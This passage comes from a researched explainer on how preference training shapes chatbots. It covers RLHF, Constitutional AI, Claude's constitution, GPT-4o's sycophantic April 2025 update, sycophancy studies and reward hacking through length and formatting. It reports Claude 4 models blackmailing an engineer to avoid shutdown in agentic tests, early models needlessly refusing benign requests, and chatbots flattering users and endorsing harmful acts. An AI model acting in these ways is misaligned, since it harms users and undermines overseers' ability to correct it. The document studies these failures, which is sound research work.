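| RLHF models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

Some early RLHF models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained the models too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. To score well on a hostile prompt, a model probably only needs to recognise it and write something like "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than giving useful help.

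Anthropic's data collection made this worse. Workers always continued red-teaming conversations with the more harmful reply, so the later turns contained few good replies to harmful requests. The reward model could learn what to avoid but not what a thoughtful refusal looks like. The researchers wanted a chatbot that could act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps persuading the user to drop it. They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to have workers choose the best reply in future.

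The conflict also showed up in the reward models. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance at judging the other quality, because the more helpful reply to a hostile prompt is usually the more harmful one.

Training on both kinds of comparison removed most of the conflict, especially in large reward models. When Anthropic gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The larger model may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, which would let it apply a different standard to each. The large chatbots also avoided the "alignment tax", the drop in benchmark performance seen in InstructGPT. Their scores on standard benchmarks rose when the prompt had no worked examples and stayed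 about the same when it had some.

Anthropic updated its models roughly weekly for about five weeks. Workers compared replies from the latest chatbots, and Anthropic added these comparisons to the existing data, trained a new reward model and used it to train a new chatbot. Anthropic did this to keep the reward model reliable as the replies improved beyond those in its original data. RLHF makes a model's replies less varied, so Anthropic offered workers several versions of the chatbot at once.

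To test whether fresh data helped beyond adding more comparisons, the researchers trained two chatbots on equal numbers of helpfulness comparisons. One was trained on the original 44,000 and the other on a mixture drawn equally from the three rows of the table. Workers preferred the chatbot trained on the mixture. But good replies are harder to tell apart, and the final reward model's accuracy in predicting workers' choices fell from 74% on the earliest data to 67% on the newest.

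Bai and colleagues also tested a filter that rejects prompts unlike those in the helpfulness data. With no harmful examples to train on, the best version ranked a harmful prompt as more unusual than an ordinary one about 85% of the time. Adding ten harmful prompts raised this to 94%. Such a filter would also reject some unusual but innocent requests.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, kept human judgements of helpfulness in the training but replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a "constitution", a short list of principles for a model to apply to its own replies. They chose the principles fairly informally, 16 for revising replies and 16 for comparing them.

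The process began with a chatbot trained only to be helpful. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested going when the shop was busy and taking small items. The researchers then had the same model criticise its reply according to a principle picked at random. Its critique was that the reply gave practical advice on committing a crime. When told to rewrite the reply, it advised against stealing and suggested food banks and assistance programmes for people who struggle to afford groceries.

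The researchers repeated this until they had four revisions. In the next critique, the model called the reply "perfect". In a later one, it called for stronger discouragement, so it added a plea not to commit a crime. In the last, it objected that talk of the law might be too intense for young children, and it removed the legal warning. The objection probably arose because the randomly chosen principle was about suitability for children.

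The first revision typically removed almost everything harmful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised replies were still generally less harmful. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well.

Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 hostile prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them and a model generated the rest. They then fine-tuned a base model on the revised replies and on helpful replies to ordinary requests.

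In the next stage, a model replaced the human rater. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each hostile prompt, and a separate model read the conversation, one of the principles and both replies. Under one principle, this judging model had to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each reply.

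For the grocery question, one reply might suggest food banks while the other refuses. Suppose the judging model gives the first an 80% probability of being better. The reward model then learns to predict 80%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4 points between the two replies' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the label only marked the first reply as better, training could keep reducing the loss by widening the gap. The researchers found that probabilities worked much better than all-or-nothing labels.

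They also tried having the judging model reason step by step before choosing. This made it assign nearly all the probability to one option, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the target gap to 0.4 points or less. Without the limit, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

The final reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by an AI and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. Reinforcement learning then worked the same way as in RLHF.

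Crowdworkers made more than 18,000 choices between versions of the chatbots. They judged the constitutional models significantly more harmless than the RLHF models, with little loss of helpfulness. The researchers described the constitutional models as "virtually never evasive". When asked about the best career path for a woman, Anthropic's earlier assistant wrote that it was unable to respond. The constitutional model advised choosing work that she was passionate about and that used her skills.

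This comparison doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people do. Anthropic had told the crowdworkers in this test to prefer replies that engaged with a request over evasive ones if they were equally harmless. The comparisons used to train the RLHF model predated that instruction and probably rewarded evasiveness. Human feedback collected under the new instruction might also have produced a less evasive assistant.

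Too much training made the constitutional models harsh or repetitive. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one called the idea false and harmful, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory replies, which seemed to help. Editing a principle and having a model redo the comparisons is much quicker than collecting new ones from people.

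### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), Claude had difficulty applying it to new situations. A new version, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, came out on January 21, 2026, and credits several Claude models as contributors.

The principles of 2022 were each a sentence or two long. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) puts the new document at more than 35,000 tokens. Much of the extra length gives reasons. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models can show good judgement in new situations only if they understand why Anthropic wants certain behaviour. The document still contains some absolute limits, including a ban on helping with biological weapons.

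Part of the text had been public since late 2025, when Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training.

*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to generate training data and rank responses. The 2022 principles had much the same uses. But the constitution hasn't replaced human raters, since Anthropic's 2026 system cards still list preference selection among the work it pays people to do.

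### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Some Claude 4 models, released in 2025, behaved badly in tests where they acted as agents, using tools such as email to carry out a task. In one fictional scenario, a model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it sometimes resorted to blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to gaps in the safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training had consisted of chats without tools, which had worked well enough for chatbots but did not carry over to agents.

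The researchers tested remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, using three scenarios in which it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained it on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well.

| Extra training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
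| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the plain examples, the assistant often did the right thing without discussing the ethical choice. To get more reasoning, the researchers added instructions about values such as honesty and transparency when generating the examples, then removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, so the fall from 15% to 3% is good evidence that its stated reasons mattered. The examples generated with the instructions may also have differed in other ways, such as the quality of the writing.

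For one set, the researchers used Claude's RLHF reward model to choose which examples to keep. This set worked even less well than the other plain examples. They think the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at identifying how to behave in these situations.

The advice data was much less like the test. In those conversations, the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, without using tools. Claude wrote the questions and answers, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, much as the 2022 model had revised its own replies. Without that rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

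Training on advice also carried over better to other situations. The model trained this way did best overall on Anthropic's automated assessment, which covered many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never committed blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods.

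Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they do not directly test training on preferences. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

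OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before its final stages of training. The documents about bad behaviour made the model worse in situations close to those described, but the effect tended to disappear after training for reasoning. In more realistic tests of chatbots and agents, the two kinds of document led to similar scores. OpenAI used a different model and different documents, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, but it suggests that other developers may not get the same benefit.

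Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on scenarios that resemble a test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The advice data is more promising, but the evidence for it comes mostly from small and medium-sized Claude models and a limited set of tests. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what it believed and what Claude believed, which suggests it had not fully taken on the intended character.

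### Needless refusals

A low misbehaviour rate doesn't show that a model avoids needless refusals. A model that declined every task would get a perfect score on the blackmail test. To measure needless refusals, researchers need to give the model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and count how many it declines. The blackmail, sabotage and framing tests don't provide that count, so they don't show how often Claude needlessly refuses requests in 2026.

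The 2022 results don't include a refusal rate either. In the helpfulness comparisons, a refusal counted against a model like any other poor answer, and the constitutional models are described as "virtually never evasive" without a figure to support it.

A chatbot can also stop refusing without becoming much more useful. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", Anthropic's earlier assistant declined to respond. The constitutional model explained that the question implied harmful stereotypes, but then encouraged the user to become an "equal opportunity employer" and to consider therapy. The user had not mentioned being an employer, and Anthropic had tried to stop its first assistant from making unwanted suggestions of therapy.

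## Flattery in ChatGPT: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users too heavily. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is one of the few cases in which a developer has described how user feedback may have made its chatbot worse.

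### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate feeling hungry and dizzy. ChatGPT obliged, with one line celebrating the "clean burn of hunger", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in the DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

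By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation), which required no retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, dated May 2, described the training and the decision to release the model.

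### A reward from thumbs

After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trains each version of ChatGPT's model by reinforcement learning with several rewards at once. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The resulting model depends on how much weight each reward has.

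The April update combined several changes, including newer data, a change in how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, and the reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 1 point higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.2 points. At 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.1. Changing the weights is therefore enough to reverse the direction in which training pushes the model, even if each reward's scores stay the same. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

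OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account reports a test of the update without the thumbs reward. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the flattery, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much. OpenAI also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

The two accounts differ on how new the practice was. The first describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of shaping the model's behaviour, while the second describes an additional reward introduced with this update. OpenAI may have used the ratings in other ways before. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second account to mean that this was the first such reward, and thought any use of thumbs-up data was risky.

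A user's thumbs rating differs from a paid rater's choice in ways that favour flattery. The user sees only one reply and usually rates it before finding out whether the advice was good. The user is also the person being flattered. A thumbs-down is still useful, as OpenAI points out, because it usually means that something went wrong.

### Why the tests didn't stop it

The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it in place of the existing model. But OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups was likely to do well in such a test, so the test was a poor check on the new reward.

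Some staff who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas flattery does most harm to people seeking help.

The model's test results were good, but the testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released the model because the trial users liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

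Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and decided that problems of behaviour or personality could block a release even when the metrics were good. It also gave more weight to testing by hand, planned an optional early trial for users, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known faults. In its first account, it had also promised to put more weight on long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several personalities.

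### When agreement beats accuracy

Two years before the incident, Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The chatbots commented more positively on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution if the user claimed to like it. The researchers also challenged correct answers by asking "Are you sure?" GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. In another test, tentatively suggesting a wrong answer could lower a chatbot's accuracy by up to 27%.

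All five chatbots had been through training on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the feedback itself. They took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers had made in 2022. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts which reply people chose:

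$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A shows more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight people seem to give that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. All else equal, a single feature could change a reply's chance of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the features with the strongest effect, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

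Reinforcement learning can magnify a preference of only six points. If agreeable replies win 56% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula gives them a reward 0.24 points higher. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, training that optimally balances reward and penalty multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by $e^{0.24/0.1}$, or about 11. A model that agreed 10% of the time before training would then agree about 55% of the time.

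Sharma and colleagues next tested whether people and reward models would choose a plainly false reply. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The Claude 2 reward model, which was trained on human feedback for helpfulness and AI feedback for harmlessness, scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the sycophantic reply below a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

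The 45% figure is more informative. Each sycophantic reply was the one another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no details. Much of the 95% may therefore reflect a preference for fuller, more persuasive writing.

Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each pair of sycophantic and explained corrective replies. They tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were also judging someone else's mistake, whereas a ChatGPT user who gives a thumbs-up may hold the false belief personally and is probably even less likely to reward a correction.

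People can also prefer an agreeable reply because the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) reanalysed Anthropic's comparisons, along with Arena votes and a dataset called Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. They used a language model to grade the user's claim and how far each reply went along with it. Its grades matched human ones about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

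| User's claim | Anthropic | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user had a fact right than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, so part of what Sharma and colleagues found was reasonable. But Arena's voters strongly favoured replies that endorsed a mistaken moral or personal claim. They are ordinary users of the site, so their votes are the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings. The Community Alignment result suggests that different raters and instructions can remove or even reverse the bias.

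### Sycophancy before any feedback

Sharma and colleagues also tracked sycophancy in Claude 2 during reinforcement learning. The model became more likely to give biased comments and repeat users' mistakes, but it was already sycophantic before this stage. They concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably also contribute to sycophancy.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training: SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects, and the second how often it sides with the user's stated opinion. The third covers behaviours in answers to personal questions, such as comforting the user, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise. The table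 gives the average for the three models in per cent, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy.

| Test | Base model | Supervised | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Personal questions | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, though the base models did worst on the first test. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Olmo 3 had the largest later rise, siding with the user's opinion 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after the final stage. That stage used automatic checks for correct answers, so the rise did not come from rewarding what people liked.

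Yang and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets were for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers describe this evidence as suggestive, since a dataset can trigger the pattern without causing sycophancy.

These results do not rule out human preferences as a partial cause of flattery. Supervised examples often come from other chatbots, so they can pass on flattery that began with human preferences. Also, none of the three models was trained with a reward based on its users' ratings. The study shows that a developer who cleans up only the preference data will leave most of the problem. But GPT-4o had already been through all of these training stages before April 2025, and the update still made it noticeably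 more flattering.

### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how often chatbots endorse what users have done and how this affects the users. The study covers 11 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and seven open-weight models.

The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. They added 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a signature, and the models endorsed these in 47% of the replies that took a clear position. A third set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, and in each case the community had decided that they were. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in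 a park with no bins. The top comment said that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

On the forum posts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. This is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks, because the models could give only one of two verdicts, and random guessing would have produced 50%. The human rate was zero because the researchers had selected only posts where the community sided against the poster. The models often disagreed with the community, but the result doesn't show why.

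The advice questions allow a better comparison, but the paper's best-known figure is misleading. The abstract reports that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". People endorsed the user's action in 39.1% of their clear verdicts. The figures for each model in Cheng and colleagues' preprint (2025) range from 77.2% to 94.3% and average 87.4%. The difference is 48 percentage points, and the *Science* paper's chart also shows the difference in percentage points, so the 49 should be read that way. The models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did, whereas a 49% increase would have raised the rate only to 58%.

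These rates exclude replies without a clear verdict, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. The researchers had good reason to exclude them, since trained annotators often disagreed about whether a vague reply was neutral or quietly supportive. But the exclusion makes the gap look larger than a user would find it. GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user's action in 19% of all its replies to these questions, compared with 12% for people.

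Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, they described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. Afterwards they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour, on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how ratings after a sycophantic reply differed from those after a critical one.

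| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but a change of half a point after one short conversation is still considerable. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Neither a warm, chatty tone nor being told that the reply came from a person affected how people judged the conflict.

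Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher across the three experiments. In the first and third, they also trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. This supports OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o incident, because the participants, like ChatGPT's users, were judging replies about themselves.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. In the live chats, one version of GPT-4o had instructions to regard the user's actions as justified, and the other to regard them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Harsh criticism may therefore account for some of the difference. Participants reported their intentions straight after the chat, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

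### Remedies in later models

OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling those of real users and used the score as a reward. On OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were less common with the fast version than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

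Cheng and colleagues report less encouraging results in their preprint. On requests for advice, GPT-5 endorsed the user's action in 90.9% of its clear verdicts, almost the same as GPT-4o's 91.3%. It also took a clear position more often, so it explicitly endorsed the user in 39% of all its replies, twice GPT-4o's share. GPT-5 did better on the statements about harmful actions, giving explicit endorsements in 4% of replies, compared with 15% for GPT-4o.

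The two sets of results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the April update, while OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest version of GPT-4o. OpenAI also used its own definition of sycophancy, and training a model on a score makes improvement on similar tests less informative. GPT-5 is probably less likely than GPT-4o to gush or endorse something harmful, but not much more likely to tell people they behaved badly in an ordinary quarrel.

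*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, also objects that if training penalises obvious flattery but still rewards replies that please the user, the model may learn to flatter less obviously. A test for gushing praise would then show an improvement even though the model was still flattering users.

Many users wanted GPT-4o back. Newgas writes in a forum post, *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, that OpenAI could conclude either that sycophancy is frightening and worth working hard to avoid, or that much of a model's popularity depends on it. The complaints are poor evidence for the second conclusion because, as Newgas also points out, the launch of GPT-4o's replacement left many users with lower limits and weaker models.

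A developer who makes a model warmer in response to such complaints takes some risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a friendly tone did not change how people judged their own conduct, so a chatbot could in principle deliver an unwelcome opinion kindly.

OpenAI later extended its work to users in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an October 2025 update prepared with more than 170 mental health experts. By OpenAI's own measure, the update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the desired behaviour. The addendum also introduced a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot, a subject OpenAI had been researching in April but had not yet included in its release tests.

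An October 2026 study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that flattery still depends heavily on what a chatbot knows about its user. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. When a profile of the user came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation also raised it, even conversation with a different person, while a long stretch of impersonal text lowered it slightly. This fits OpenAI's suspicion about memory. It also means that a model can pass a test on isolated questions but behave worse for a regular user.

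Using a model instead of people as the judge does not automatically solve the problem. The Meta researchers chose values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. They then trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using marking criteria that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, emphasising them produced 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The effect is modest, and randomly chosen values sometimes had the opposite effect. But a developer who writes "be supportive" into a judge's instructions may be unintentionally rewarding flattery.

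### Goblins

The choice of personalities that OpenAI had promised after the April incident led to another unwanted habit, the overuse of "goblin" and "gremlin", mostly in metaphors. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. It found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the model's launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common.

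OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so they were nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy's replies as in others. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, a training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had favoured outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

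The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of creatures became more common in Nerdy replies during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without those instructions. The model had learned a general habit from a reward for one style. OpenAI then made this worse by using some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many more mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

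This is better evidence about the cause than OpenAI gave for the flattery of April 2025, because the company compared the reward's scores for outputs with and without the words, and tracked the habit through training. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to stop it from mentioning goblins.

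## Tuning for votes and for longer chats: Llama 4 and the Chai app

Developers can learn what users like from thumbs ratings, as with ChatGPT, but also from users' votes between chatbots on public comparison sites and from whether they continue a conversation. In April 2025 Meta advertised Llama 4 with the score of a version tuned for conversation, which ranked far higher in such votes than the version Meta released. In an experiment published in 2023, the companion app Chai used signs of engagement to choose its chatbots' replies. Conversations got longer and more users came back, but the experiment did not measure whether the chats benefited them.

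### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, anyone can type a prompt and read answers from two anonymous models. The user then votes for one answer or declares a tie.

A simple count of wins would favour models that faced weak opponents. Arena therefore fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes to find the scores that best predict the results. This also lets it rank models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time, and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula places A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, and predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

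A vote records which answer someone liked, but not why. The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about it, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. The paper also suggests that a fast answer may seem more reliable, though Lambert points out that people can think less of a reasoning model that replies too quickly.

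### Meta's two versions of Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. Its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two models released that day, had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it in second place. But the downloadable Maverick was a different version. Arena soon added it to the ranking, and by April 12 it stood at 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Scores often differ only marginally, so the 30-place difference may overstate the gap in quality.

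Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. This version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), Lambert called its character "juvenile" but thought the released version was quite smart and had a reasonable tone.

Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name. Arena's operators replied that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". They announced a policy change in the same statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced.

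Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to hosting services that were still setting up the models. In January 2026, The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, had told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Both accounts can be true, because a company can pick a different model for each test without training any of them on the questions.

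Meta's announcement describes how the company trained the released Maverick but not how the experimental version differed. Meta may have trained the experimental version on people's votes, used a reward model that scored chatty answers higher, or given it different examples to imitate.

### Why longer answers win

Long answers probably helped the experimental version. In OpenAI's 2020 summariser, length accounted for about a third of the feedback model's lead over a supervised model. In chatbots, length can account for a much larger share of the gain in reward.

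*A Long Way to Go* (2023) groups answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compares the average reward in each group before and after PPO. If training had mainly improved the content, rewards should have risen within each group. They did on average, but unevenly, and by much less than the model gained by writing longer answers.

Suppose long answers earn a reward of 1 and short ones 0, and a model writes equal numbers of each, so its average reward is 0.5. Training then adds 0.1 to the reward at both lengths and makes 90% of the answers long, which raises the average to 1.0. Better answers of the same length account for only 0.1 of that 0.5 gain.

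The rewards depended heavily on length in two of the study's three datasets. In the third, length mattered less, probably because the answers were already close to the maximum length before PPO. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, the resulting chatbots did about as well as those trained with ordinary PPO.

Even a weak human preference for length can cause this. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the length bias in human preference data as "consistent but modest", and finds that length alone cannot separate chosen answers from rejected ones. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight bias of this kind. As with flattery, a small but steady advantage in reward can change a large share of a model's answers, and adding words is easier than improving the content.

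Newer reward models can have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models score a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. The table shows how often they did, in per cent, when the correct solution was short and when it was long.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, an older model | 49.5 | 83.7 |
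| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |

The researchers then corrected for length. The Llama-based model's accuracy on long correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with almost no change on short ones. DeBERTa's accuracy on long solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. It seems to have been judging these solutions by length, with little ability to tell whether the mathematics was right.

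Formatting has similar effects. According to *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favour features such as lists, links, bold text and emojis. A reward model became significantly biased even when biased examples made up less than 1% of its training data. Like length, formatting is easier to change than quality, so a chatbot in training soon learns to use it to score higher.

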